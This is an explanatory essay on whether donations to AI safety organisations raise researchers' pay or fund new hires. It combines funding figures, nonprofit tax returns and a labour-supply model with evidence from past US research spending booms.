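# Do donations to AI safety organisations raise researchers' pay, and should donors fund salaries directly?

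## Where does a donation to an AI safety organisation go?

AI safety research is work on how to stop AI systems from causing serious harm and how to build systems that do what people intend. Technical researchers examine the inner workings of models, test them for dangerous abilities, and design training and monitoring methods that should still work when a model misbehaves. The rest of the work is policy, governance and advocacy. Nearly all of it depends on skilled people, and a large part of what donors give to AI safety organisations is spent on pay.

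An organisation with an extra few hundred thousand dollars might hire a researcher who would otherwise have done something else, or it might give its existing staff raises. A donor who wants more safety research will usually care which of these happens. That depends partly on who works in the field, who already funds it, and how its organisations spend their money.

### Who employs the researchers

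About 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in September 2025, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on other work. Three years earlier, the estimates were 300 and 100. Of those doing technical research, about 350 worked at nonprofits and small companies, 130 in university groups, 90 at frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and 50 at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The biggest employer in policy work was the European AI Office, with about 50 people.

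These numbers are rough estimates based on organisations' websites and guesses about how many staff at each place work on safety. They leave out academics who do safety work under another name and include few independent researchers, who live on grants. The frontier lab figure may be the least reliable. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people working on safety at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred.

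Donations reach only part of the AI safety workforce. They fund nonprofits, independent researchers and many university groups, while investors and customers pay for the safety teams at frontier labs and taxpayers pay for the government institutes. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (January 2025 version) judged that philanthropic funders supported most of the academic safety groups it named.

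### Who funds them

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they expected about $1 billion for AI in 2026 from Good Ventures, before counting the dozens of other funders they advise.

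The other funders are all smaller, though several are growing quickly. The table uses Coefficient Giving's own figures and, for the others, estimates from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mainly for Moskovitz and Tuna | $351M | over $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60M | $350M |
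| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | none | $250M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant process financed by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35M | $20–40M |

The 2026 column is rough because the Longview figure is a half-year total doubled and the OpenAI Foundation figure is extrapolated from $130 million in grants so far. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, gives away only about $3 million a year and is being reorganised. Including the smaller funders, the total is somewhat over $500 million for 2025 and about $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives to another.

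So funding may have more than tripled in a year, whereas technical headcount grew by between a fifth and a quarter a year up to 2025. Part of the gap arises because funders announce multi-year grants all at once. Coefficient Giving's 2026 total, for example, includes $68 million for the research group Epoch AI that covers three years. But unless hiring has sped up enormously, much of the new money must be going to something other than extra staff, possibly higher pay, computing power or reserves.

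### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a sale that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Many of its staff have said they will give large amounts away, and a public market makes it far easier to turn shares into donations. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) separates the promised money into a company fund, staff gifts and the founders' pledges.

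Anthropic has put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, but has given no timetable for paying any of that out. Employees have pledged stock worth an estimated $23 billion. Anthropic matches those gifts one to one for newer staff and three to one for longer-serving staff, which would add roughly $53 billion. The seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, or $112 billion at the listing price. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

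*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders may have to wait until that November. Staff could delay donations further by putting shares in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for passing the money on.

No one knows how much will go to AI safety either, and charities working on global poverty and animal welfare are preparing for the same donors. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to giving. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this widely reported forecast covers all of American philanthropy and assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list. If Anthropic staff gave away a tenth of their pledged and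 matched shares each year, and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would get about $760 million a year, not far short of what Coefficient Giving is committing now. Both fractions are invented, and the true ones could easily be several times larger or smaller.

Some organisations refuse money from certain donors. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it does not accept donations from AI companies, their executives, or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions (*Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*).

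Even so, Coefficient Giving already cites the wave of new donors expected from the windfall as one of its reasons for spending faster in 2026. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. The listing also ties the field's income to the share price of the companies it studies. When Anthropic's stock rises, safety nonprofits may receive bigger gifts, but the other jobs open to their researchers also become more lucrative.

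### What the organisations spend it on

American charities above a modest size must file a Form 990 every year, a public tax return listing their income, spending, assets and senior staff pay. These returns are the best evidence available on where donations go, but they are published with a delay, so the ones below are for 2024, before most of the recent growth in funding.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest nonprofits in the field, is the simplest case. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) shows that it spent $6.5 million in 2024. Of this, $4.9 million (75 per cent) went on pay and benefits, $0.3 million on grants, and $1.3 million on everything else, including rent and computing. MIRI employed 28 people at some point in the year.

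Other tax returns look quite different at first sight. Wages made up half of METR's spending, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, but only a quarter at Redwood Research, a technical lab, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. Pay and benefits made up 22 per cent of spending at Palisade Research, which studies AI systems' ability to hack and deceive.

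| Nonprofit | Spending in 2024 | Pay as a share of spending | Net assets, in years of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $6.5M | 75% (with benefits) | 2.3 |
| METR | $8.2M | 50% (wages only) | 0.7 |
| Redwood Research | $2.9M | 25% (wages only) | 2.2 |
| Palisade Research | $1.5M | 22% (with benefits) | 1.5 |

The low figures understate how much these organisations spend on people. Palisade's tax return, republished by the nonprofit filings website Siviq, shows 22 per cent of spending on pay and 36 per cent on contract research, which is also mostly a way of paying people. Palisade had three employees on its American payroll and 18 people doing research in Europe. If contract research is included, close to three-fifths of its spending went on people, compared with 11 per cent on information technology and 5 per cent on rent. Redwood probably also pays people in ways that its wage figure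 leaves out. Its three best-paid staff account for nearly all the wages it reported in 2024, yet about ten people worked there the following year.

Form 990 has no line for compute, the rented processing power that researchers need to run experiments on AI models. Palisade presumably includes it in the 11 per cent for information technology. That share may well rise, since Coefficient Giving now encourages its grantees to ask for more compute.

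*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* suggests that a researcher costs an organisation roughly twice their gross salary once benefits, payroll taxes, office space, travel and compute are included. The ratio varies a lot between organisations, though. It was 1.6 at MIRI and 3.3 at Redwood in the returns the overview used.

### What one more donation does

A donor needs to know how an organisation would use the marginal donation, meaning the next gift it receives on top of what it would have had anyway. None of the above shows this, because an organisation that spends 75 per cent of its budget on pay might put all of its next donation into compute or savings.

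If a nonprofit with 20 researchers receives an unexpected, unrestricted $400,000, it could hire one more researcher on $200,000 for a year, on the rule of thumb above. Or it could raise the pay of its existing researchers (incumbents) by up to $20,000 each. The pass-through to pay is the share of extra spending that goes to higher pay for incumbents instead of additional staff. It would be zero if the nonprofit only hired and 100 per cent if it only gave raises, but it could do some of each. Raises are a plausible use of the money, since Coefficient Giving says it encourages its strongest grantees to think about "higher salaries to compete for top talent".

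The nonprofit could also keep the $400,000. METR took in $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, so about 40 per cent of that year's income went into reserves. Redwood received $13.9 million in 2021 and spent $2.3 million. In 2024 it received $22,060 and drew on its savings to spend $2.9 million, so a gift from 2021 may have paid somebody's salary three years later.

This caution is well founded. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, gave AI safety projects about $32 million in seven months. Then his company, FTX, went bankrupt, and many recipients of later grants had to return the money. Reserves only postpone the choice between hiring and raises, though they can postpone it for years.

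In a fourth case, the gift changes nothing at the organisation that receives it. Suppose a nonprofit plans to spend $5 million next year, and Coefficient Giving intends to cover whatever other donors do not. Someone gives $100,000, and Coefficient Giving reduces its grant by the same amount. The nonprofit still has $5 million, so the gift leads to no new hires or raises. In effect, the donor has given $100,000 to Coefficient Giving, and the gift's impact depends on what Coefficient Giving does with the money it saved.

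This is a bigger worry in AI safety than in most charitable fields because one funder dominates. In early 2025 Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, and many organisations got around 80 per cent of their budgets from it. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is its main constraint, so money it does not spend on one safety group may stay invested rather than go to other safety work soon.

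Still, dollar-for-dollar replacement is probably not the norm. A funder that urges its grantees to propose bigger plans has little reason to cut their grants when someone else donates. Coefficient Giving also published *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) to recruit other donors. It funds some work only in part or not at all. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, a post from early 2025, mentions political campaigns, many think tanks outside the United States, and most research on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems.

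MIRI was among the organisations that Good Ventures had stopped supporting by then, so a gift to MIRI was unlikely to displace a Good Ventures grant. In 2024, MIRI spent $6.5 million and took in $1.5 million, including investment income. It ended the year with enough reserves to cover more than two years' spending, so another donation would at first have made those reserves last a little longer rather than paid for a new researcher.

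## When does extra money raise pay, and when does it hire more people?

Even if a nonprofit spends its next donation instead of saving it, and no other funder cuts its grant in response, there is a simple argument that the donation will achieve nothing. Only a small number of people can do useful AI safety research, and money cannot quickly produce more of them. The ones who want to do it already are. So when donors give the field 20 per cent more, its organisations bid against one another for the same people until everyone's pay is 20 per cent higher, and the same researchers go on doing the same research.

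This argument fails if several good researchers can replace one excellent one, because organisations would then respond to rising pay by hiring the good ones. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* argues that quantity does not easily make up for quality in AI research, just as several people cannot take the place of a single sprinter in a race. The argument also fails if no other employers compete for the same researchers. A nonprofit whose staff had nowhere else to go could raise their pay when a donation arrived, but it would not have to.

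Economists made the same argument about science in general long before AI safety had much money. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, points out that spending on researchers equals their number times their average wage, so if the number cannot change, any rise in spending must raise wages. Romer separates this from the more familiar worry that a subsidy replaces money somebody else would have spent. Even if every subsidised dollar adds to total spending, the whole increase can still go into wages.

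Versions of the argument have circulated for years in effective altruism, the movement from which AI safety drew many of its early staff and donors. In a 2018 discussion under the forum post *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on…*, a commenter guessed that recent extra donations to two of the movement's charities had gone to things like higher salaries, regranting and advertising, with little going to extra hiring. *Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid, here is why* also raises concerns about how more funding affects pay, and suggests that grantmakers agree on a common salary formula. Another forum commenter imagined a second billionaire starting to fund AI safety work. An organisation could use the money for impact or just pay its employees more, and the commenter added, "I don’t see a real way to discern the two."

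An organisation's payroll shows how much of the extra spending on pay went to raises for existing staff and how much went to new hires. It is much harder to tell whether the raises kept anyone from leaving, because nobody can observe who would have resigned without them.

### How the split depends on supply

In practice some people would move into safety research for better pay, so the useful question is how many. A small model gives the answer for any assumption about supply. Let w be a researcher's yearly pay, L the number of researchers, and B the field's total spending on their pay:

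B = wL

Assume that all researchers earn the same, and that the number available depends on pay as follows:

L = A·w^e

Here A is a constant that reflects how many people have the skills and the interest. The supply elasticity, e, is the percentage by which the number of available researchers rises when pay rises by one per cent. Putting the second equation into the first gives B = A·w^(1+e), and so:

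w = (B/A)^(1/(1+e))

Pay therefore grows in proportion to B^(1/(1+e)). The number of researchers is B divided by w, so it grows in proportion to B^(e/(1+e)).

If the budget rises by 1 per cent, pay rises by about 1/(1+e) per cent and staff numbers by about e/(1+e) per cent, where e is the elasticity of labour supply. The pass-through, meaning the share of a small budget increase that goes to higher pay, is therefore 1/(1+e). It is 100 per cent when e is 0, as in the pessimistic argument, 50 per cent when e is 1, and 25 per cent when e is 3.

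Suppose a field has 100 researchers who each earn $200,000, so it spends $20 million a year on pay. Donors then raise that budget by 20 per cent, or $4 million.

| Supply elasticity | New pay | Researchers | Extra money to incumbents | Extra money to new hires | Cost per extra researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $240,000 | 100 | $4.0M | none | no hires |
| 0.5 | $225,800 | 106.3 | $2.6M | $1.4M | $638,000 |
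| 1 | $219,100 | 109.5 | $1.9M | $2.1M | $419,000 |
| 3 | $209,300 | 114.7 | $0.9M | $3.1M | $273,000 |
| Unlimited | $200,000 | 120 | none | $4.0M | $200,000 |

(The incumbents' shares come out slightly below 1/(1+e) because 20 per cent is not a small increase.)

The last column is probably the most useful to a donor. When e is 0.5, a new researcher earns $225,800 but costs the field $638,000, because most of the money goes to people who already worked in the field. A donor who budgets $200,000 per hire would expect the $4 million to add 20 researchers, but it would add only six.

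The true elasticity could be lower still. *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), an article by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, argued that money in the movement had grown faster than the number of people. In a forum discussion on that theme, somebody involved in hiring at the charity guessed that doubling salaries might enlarge the pool of available people by about 10 per cent, which implies an elasticity of roughly 0.14. The field in the example would then get two extra researchers for its $4 million, and about $3.5 million of that would go to researchers already working there.

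This guess was based on the idea that the most committed people care little about money. A reply in the same discussion pointed out that such people should give most of a raise away, so much of the $3.5 million would come back to charities. If they would keep it, pay does matter to them, and it probably also matters to people who are thinking of joining them.

I find this reply fairly persuasive against the idea that researchers ignore pay, but it does not address the other reason for a low elasticity, which is that very few people have the skills.

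### What one more hire costs

The same arithmetic applies when a single employer adds one person. If everyone must earn the same, the employer has to raise everyone's pay to whatever the new researcher requires. The extra worker therefore costs the employer that worker's wage plus the raise for each person already employed (Econlib, 2013).

The nonprofit in the earlier example has 20 researchers, each paid $200,000. If the best available candidate will not come for less than $210,000, and the nonprofit gives the other 20 a $10,000 raise to match, the hire would cost $410,000 a year before any office space or computing. A $400,000 donation that looked large enough for one researcher and all their overheads would not cover the pay alone.

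McGraw Hill's *Monopsony*, a textbook supplement on markets with a single buyer, writes pay as a function of staff numbers, w(L), so the wage bill is w(L)·L. Differentiating this gives the general formula for the cost of one more worker, w + L·w′(L), where w′(L) is the rise in pay needed to attract that worker. If the elasticity of labour supply, e, is constant, w′(L) equals w/(eL) and the cost is w(1 + 1/e). At a wage of $200,000, one more worker costs $600,000 when e is 0.5, $400,000 when e is 1 and about $267,000 when e is 3.

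The supply of researchers is normally more elastic for a single nonprofit than for the whole field, because one nonprofit can also recruit from other safety organisations. Hiring therefore looks cheaper to each organisation than it is for the field as a whole.

An employer can avoid much of the cost by paying only the newcomer more. Economics Help's *Questions on monopsony* gives the example of a mine that creates a special post or job title at £110 while its existing workers stay on £100. The nonprofit above would save $200,000 a year by doing the same.

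Across a whole field, paying newcomers more than incumbents could make a large difference to hiring. Suppose each new researcher is paid just enough to attract them, and all 100 incumbents stay on $200,000. The extra $4 million then hires about 17 people when e is 0.5, compared with six under equal pay. It hires 18 instead of 10 when e is 1, and 19 instead of 15 when e is 3. On these numbers, how organisations set pay matters at least as much as the elasticity.

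They are unlikely to get the full saving, though. With an elasticity of 0.5, the last newcomer would earn about $274,000 alongside colleagues on $200,000. Those colleagues might find out, and they could get the higher salary by moving to another organisation. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* reports that about a third of respondents to a 2017 survey of effective altruism leaders thought a higher salary for a new hire would force them to raise existing salaries to avoid resentment.

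Employers can also grow without raising pay by spending more on recruitment to find people who would accept the current salary. *A generalised model of monopsony* (Manning, 2001) adds this spending to the standard model. How far an employer can grow this way depends on how fast recruitment costs rise, and Manning's estimates from British data suggest that each additional person costs more to recruit than the one before.

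A hire can be worth making even if it means raising everyone's pay. One example in the forum discussion about salaries was an organisation with ten staff, each of whom earns $100,000 a year and produces work worth $1 million. If the organisation has to double everyone's pay to get an eleventh person, its wage bill rises by $1.2 million, which is more than the $1 million of work it gains. If a 20 per cent raise is enough, the bill rises by only $320,000. The break-even raise is about 80 per cent. The $1 million figure is the weak point in this calculation, because nobody knows how to put a reliable price on a year of safety research.

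### Fixed salary scales and queues of applicants

The model assumes that pay adjusts until the number of suitable people matches the number of jobs. Many nonprofits instead set a salary scale and turn applicants away. If the scale stays at $200,000 and 20 suitable people are waiting, the extra $4 million hires all 20 and current staff get no raise. The elasticity matters only once everyone waiting has been hired.

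An organisation can have many applicants but few suitable ones. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, which discusses a 2018 survey of effective altruism organisations, put the chance of any one application succeeding at under 10 per cent. It also explains why the next-best candidate may be worth much less than the last person hired. In its made-up example, every hire uses $100,000 of a manager's time. Candidates who produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 are therefore worth $50,000, $10,000 and nothing to the organisation, before subtracting their salaries.

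A shortage of managers' time can also stop an organisation from hiring people it wants. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on…* describes small organisations that limit how fast they grow because new staff need training and supervision. Such an organisation can take on only so many people each year and rejects good applicants after that. More money then won't add researchers, at least until the organisation has more managers. The extra money may well go into raises even though there are plenty of applicants, which the simple supply model doesn't predict.

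The answer can also differ between jobs in the same organisation. One commenter on that post thought organisations focused on the long-term future would hire almost every senior candidate who met their very high standards, but had more talented junior applicants than they could supervise. A donation might therefore bring in junior staff at the existing salary while mostly raising pay for senior staff.

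If an organisation has a fixed pay scale and no queue of applicants, it cannot spend a donation on researchers. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* compares this to a wage ceiling, which generally produces a shortage of workers. The donation stays in reserves until the organisation raises its pay scale, and then the pass-through calculation applies.

### When frontier labs set the wage

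Frontier labs have far more money than safety nonprofits, so their offers may determine what nonprofits have to pay. Fortune's *Anthropic IPO could create millionaires but company worried about money over mission* (2026) reports base salaries at Anthropic of $400,000 and more. Suppose that plenty of suitable people would leave a lab for a nonprofit salary of $200,000, and none would leave for less. Nonprofits are too small to affect what labs pay, so they can hire as many of these people as they can afford at $200,000. The $4 million then pays for 20 researchers and no raises, as in the bottom row of the table.

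Extra money can hire more people without raising pay only if many people would accept the same pay discount, meaning the income a researcher gives up by taking a safety job. But those willing to give up the most have probably moved already, and the next ones will want a smaller discount. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* gives the example of candidates who could earn $75,000 at another nonprofit or $150,000 at a company, and suggests offering around $100,000 to win over the undecided ones. That advice makes sense only if higher offers attract more people, so the wage isn't fixed.

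Rising lab pay can also make it look as if an entire donation went to existing researchers. Suppose the supply of researchers depends on the ratio of nonprofit pay to lab pay, with an elasticity of 1. Lab pay rises by 20 per cent in the same year that donors add $4 million to the field's $20 million. Nonprofit pay also rises by 20 per cent, to $240,000, and the number of researchers stays at 100.

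Without the donation, however, nonprofit pay would have risen to only about $219,100 and the field would have shrunk to 91 researchers, so the $4 million kept nine people in the field. Anyone who compared only the payrolls before and after would conclude that the donation had done nothing. The example also shows why pay and donations can rise together when neither causes the other, since an AI boom makes labs richer and their shareholders more generous.

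### Supply this year and in five years

The supply of qualified workers normally responds to extra money more slowly than pay does. *Rerouting the pork barrel*, a commentary on research subsidies, observes that journalists and lawyers cannot easily switch to electrical engineering just because the money looks good. Over several years, though, students can choose different courses and engineers can retrain.

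Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 in the first year and 3 after five years, and donors provide the extra $4 million every year. In the first year, pay rises to $225,800 and the field gains six researchers. By the fifth year, the field has gained almost 15 in total, and pay has fallen to $209,300. Employers rarely cut salaries, so they would probably freeze pay for several years instead, which would slow hiring somewhat.

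If the $4 million arrives only once, existing researchers get most of it, and newcomers who have spent two years retraining find that the jobs are gone. People considering a career change may anticipate this, so a funder who can credibly promise several years of support should get more researchers per dollar than one who gives the same amount unpredictably.

Supply does not always become elastic with time, either. Romer thought American universities were a serious obstacle, partly because students knew little about pay. A pay rise cannot draw potential recruits into a field if they do not hear about it. An assistant asked 60 leading graduate programmes in science, mathematics and engineering for information, as an applicant would. None supplied figures on graduates' salaries, whereas seven of ten business schools included them in their first reply.

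Recruiting from abroad may be quicker. American universities expanded doctoral training in science and engineering between 1986 and 1995. According to Romer, the number of doctorates awarded each year to US citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number awarded to foreigners doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. These students were responding to extra places as well as to pay, so the figures are only a loose guide to how strongly the supply of researchers responds to pay.

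People can enter AI safety by shorter routes than a doctorate, and the field's technical workforce roughly doubled in the three years to 2025. It is therefore implausible that the supply of researchers is permanently fixed, but we can't tell from this growth how many of the newcomers came because of the money.

### Money spent on compute

By a rule of thumb, a researcher costs twice their salary, so each one in the example needs another $200,000 a year for compute and other overheads. Part of any extra spending then covers these overheads for new hires, which leaves less for raises. If overheads are k per researcher, the pass-through on a small increase in spending is 1/(1 + e(1 + k/w)). When k equals w, the pass-through is 50 per cent if e is 0.5, 33 per cent if e is 1 and 14 per cent if e is 3.

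The lower figures do not mean that more researchers are hired. Each extra researcher now costs $200,000 more than before, so the same $4 million pays for fewer of them. If little of the money went to raises, the donor still needs to know what the rest paid for.

An organisation could also spend the whole donation on compute for its existing staff. This would not raise pay or add staff, but it might let researchers run experiments they could not otherwise afford. Romer accepted that research subsidies could work this way when equipment is easy to buy. He objected that subsidising equipment directly would be far cheaper than subsidising all research spending, since equipment made up only 5 to 7 per cent of that spending at American universities.

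A donor can follow that advice by restricting a grant to compute. This works best when the organisation would not have bought the compute anyway. If it had already budgeted $500,000 for compute, a grant of that size frees the same amount for salaries, which could go to either raises or new hires.

### Hiring from other safety teams

An organisation can grow quickly without adding anyone to the field. Suppose two nonprofits each employ 50 researchers at $200,000 a year, and no one else can do the work. A donor gives $4 million to the first, and competition pushes pay at both up to $240,000. The first can now afford 58 researchers, and the second only 42. The donor sees eight new hires, but they all came from the second nonprofit.

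With an elasticity of 1, the result is better. Pay rises to $219,100, the funded nonprofit gains about 14 researchers and the other loses four, so the field gains between nine and ten. Counting only the funded nonprofit's gain still overstates the donation's effect by almost half.

The unfunded nonprofit is worse off even though none of its money was taken away. Goolsbee (1998) makes this point about government research spending in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* The spending raises scientists' wages, which increases costs at firms that receive no federal support and crowds out some of their research.

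Moving researchers between organisations can still be worthwhile if they do better work in the new place. Romer noted that even strong supporters of government grants hesitated to claim that officials could allocate scientists better than the market did. Donors to AI safety may have a better case, since companies have little commercial reason to fund some kinds of safety research. But a donor who relies on this argument needs to believe that the grantee does better work than the particular teams it hires from, not just that it does good work.

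When a nonprofit hires a researcher from a frontier lab's safety team, the field gains a researcher if the lab fills the vacancy with someone new to safety. If the lab leaves the post empty, the number of researchers in the field stays the same. If the lab hires from a second nonprofit, that nonprofit now has the vacancy.

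## What happened to scientists' pay when other research budgets grew?

No one seems to have measured the supply elasticity of AI safety researchers, so any pass-through figure for the field starts from a guess. But governments have raised research spending quickly several times, and economists have studied the effect on scientists' pay. Few of these studies calculated a pass-through. Where their results allow it, dividing the percentage rise in pay by the percentage rise in the money available for pay gives a rough estimate.

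### Defence research in the 1980s

The best-known study, by Goolsbee in 1998, compared changes in federal spending on research and development (R&D) with scientists' wages from 1968 to 1994. The wage data came from the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey. Pay rose when federal spending did, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers.

Romer cites Goolsbee's figures for the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984. Federal R&D spending rose by 11 per cent as a share of GDP, which raised physicists' pay by an estimated 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 per cent. If the money available to pay each group also rose by 11 per cent, the pass-through was 56 per cent for physicists and 45 per cent for aeronautical engineers, which implies supply elasticities of about 0.8 and 1.2.

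That assumption is doubtful, because private employers also paid physicists. If federal money covered only half of physicists' wages, an 11 per cent increase would have added 5.5 per cent to the total, which is too little to fund a 6.2 per cent raise even with no new hires. Leaving out private employers therefore makes the pass-through look too low. But a defence build-up probably sent physicists and aeronautical engineers more than their usual share of the new money, and ignoring that makes the pass-through look too high.

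Another result from the same study gives a similar answer. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research government money buys may be 30 to 50 per cent too high, because they ignore the rise in wages. If an estimate is 30 per cent too high, a government that expects 130 extra units of research gets 100, and about 23 per cent of its money is spent on higher pay. If the estimate is 50 per cent too high, that share is about 33 per cent.

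Those are shares of all research spending, including equipment. *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D* (Campbell, Nelson and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US Congressional Budget Office, estimates that 54 per cent of federal non-defence R&D money pays for labour. On that basis, 43 to 62 per cent of the extra money for people went into raises. This agrees with the earlier figures, but is only mildly reassuring because both calculations use Goolsbee's wage estimates.

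*Rerouting the pork barrel* reports that most of the money went to higher salaries, but Goolsbee claims only "a significant fraction" in his own summary.

The best evidence that research spending caused the raises is that aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers got them, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not. This makes a general engineering boom an unlikely explanation. Weapons production is harder to rule out, because companies that build military aircraft also hire aeronautical engineers and were probably busier in the same years. The evidence is also limited because it comes from a single federal budget, which had only a few large rises and falls in 27 years.

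### Did the money also add researchers?

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) is the main later challenge to Goolsbee's crowding-out argument. It uses data on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on French firms. To isolate the effect of public money, it relies on predicted changes in defence R&D, which are less likely to depend on how promising an industry's research looks. When government-funded R&D in an industry or firm rose by 10 per cent, private R&D there rose by 5 to 6 per cent.

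More private spending does not by itself contradict Goolsbee, because a company that pays the same researchers more also spends more. But an earlier summary of the study, quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, reports that R&D employment increased and that the extra spending was "not just higher labor costs". That wording allows for some rise in pay but doesn't include the numbers needed to calculate a pass-through. Some of the new staff may also have come from other industries.

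Campbell and colleagues know of only one nationwide estimate of how federal research funding changes the number of researchers. In that estimate, the number rises for about five years after a funding increase and returns to its original level after about ten. The extra spending has also disappeared by then, so the researchers may leave because the funding has ended. The number of new doctorates in science and engineering barely changes until about the sixth year and peaks around the tenth.

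Freeman and Salzman describe a model from 1971 in which pay, jobs and student numbers rise and fall in cycles because students take years to qualify. Someone who starts a degree when pay is high may graduate when there are too many scientists for the available jobs. Goolsbee's estimates therefore probably apply best to the early years of a spending increase, before many new graduates arrive.

### Paying for supply instead of demand

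Romer concluded that the American government was subsidising demand for scientists when it should have been subsidising supply. Research grants and tax credits make employers want more scientists but do little to help universities train them. American employment in R&D grew from about 0.3 per cent of the labour force in 1950 to 0.8 per cent in the late 1960s, and then showed no strong trend.

Plenty of students wanted to become scientists. Among white students entering American universities, 12 per cent planned to major in natural sciences and 9 per cent in engineering, but only 8 per cent of white graduates had majored in natural sciences and 5 per cent in engineering. Minority students dropped out of these subjects at an even higher rate. Romer partly blamed universities. Each department had a fixed number of staff, so when science became popular it was easier to make the courses harder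 than to expand them. At a sample of selective universities, 54 per cent of students in second-level mathematics courses got an A or a B, compared with 85 per cent in English.

The number of undergraduate engineering degrees was the same in 1995 as in 1981. Over the same period, the number of master's degrees in engineering grew by about 70 per cent, partly because of foreign students, whose share of these degrees rose from 22 per cent in 1975 to 39 per cent in 1995.

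Romer therefore proposed spending to increase the supply of scientists: grants to universities that produced more science graduates, objective exams in science subjects, and a new kind of fellowship for graduate students. This evidence does not give a pass-through figure. The degree numbers do not show how students would have responded to a known rise in pay, and Romer accepted that poor job prospects for people with doctorates may have put some students off. But the evidence does suggest that too few training places can be mistaken for a lack of talent.

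### The doubling of the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress roughly doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of basic biomedical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, did not estimate the effect on pay. They report that the budget grew by 76 per cent after adjusting for consumer prices, and by 66 per cent after adjusting for the cost of biomedical research, which includes salaries. Research costs therefore rose about 6 per cent more than consumer prices.

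If higher pay explains the whole 6 per cent and pay made up 54 per cent of costs, salaries rose about 11 per cent more than consumer prices while the payroll grew by 76 per cent. Existing staff would then have received about 15 per cent of the extra payroll, which implies a supply elasticity between 4 and 5.

The true figure could be lower, because American wages were rising faster than prices in the late 1990s anyway. It could also be higher, because biomedical researchers had other funders. If NIH paid for half of their work and the other funders' budgets did not grow, the field's payroll grew by only 38 per cent, and the pass-through was closer to 30 per cent.

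Even 30 per cent is well below the figures for defence, and immigration may be part of the reason. Much of the growth in postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate) came from people born abroad. About half of the foreign-born postdocs had trained outside the United States. Defence laboratories hired only US citizens for critical research, so they could not fill those jobs with foreign researchers.

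Although little of the new money went into raises, the number of scientists did not grow in proportion to the budget. Postdocs in the biological sciences increased by 18 per cent during the doubling, and senior life-science faculty by 13 per cent. Grants also grew, with new awards averaging about $217,000 in 1997 and $345,000 in 2003, while their number rose by 30 per cent. The rest of the money presumably paid for technicians, students, equipment and overheads. An estimate based only on the number of postdocs would therefore have overstated the share that went into raises, putting it at about three-quarters.

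It is unclear how much extra research the increase produced. The number of biomedical publications from American laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999. Freeman and Van Reenen could not rule out an improvement in quality, but they suspected that NIH would have got more research by spreading the increase over a longer period. They argued that opening five laboratories at once is probably more than five times as disruptive as opening one.

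The NIH budget rose by only 3 per cent in 2004 and not at all in 2007, so inflation reduced its value. By 2006, NIH was making 20 per cent fewer new awards than in 2003, and the success rate for first-time applicants had fallen from 20.5 to 14.7 per cent. Established researchers submitted more proposals to protect their laboratories, which increased competition.

Much of the harm fell on younger scientists. In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs found academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen expected that no more than 20 to 30 per cent of the larger number of postdocs in the 2000s would find one. The share of NIH's main research grants going to scientists aged 35 or under fell from 22 per cent in 1980 to 3 per cent in 2005. This decline began long before NIH's budget doubled, but NIH did not use the extra money to reverse it.

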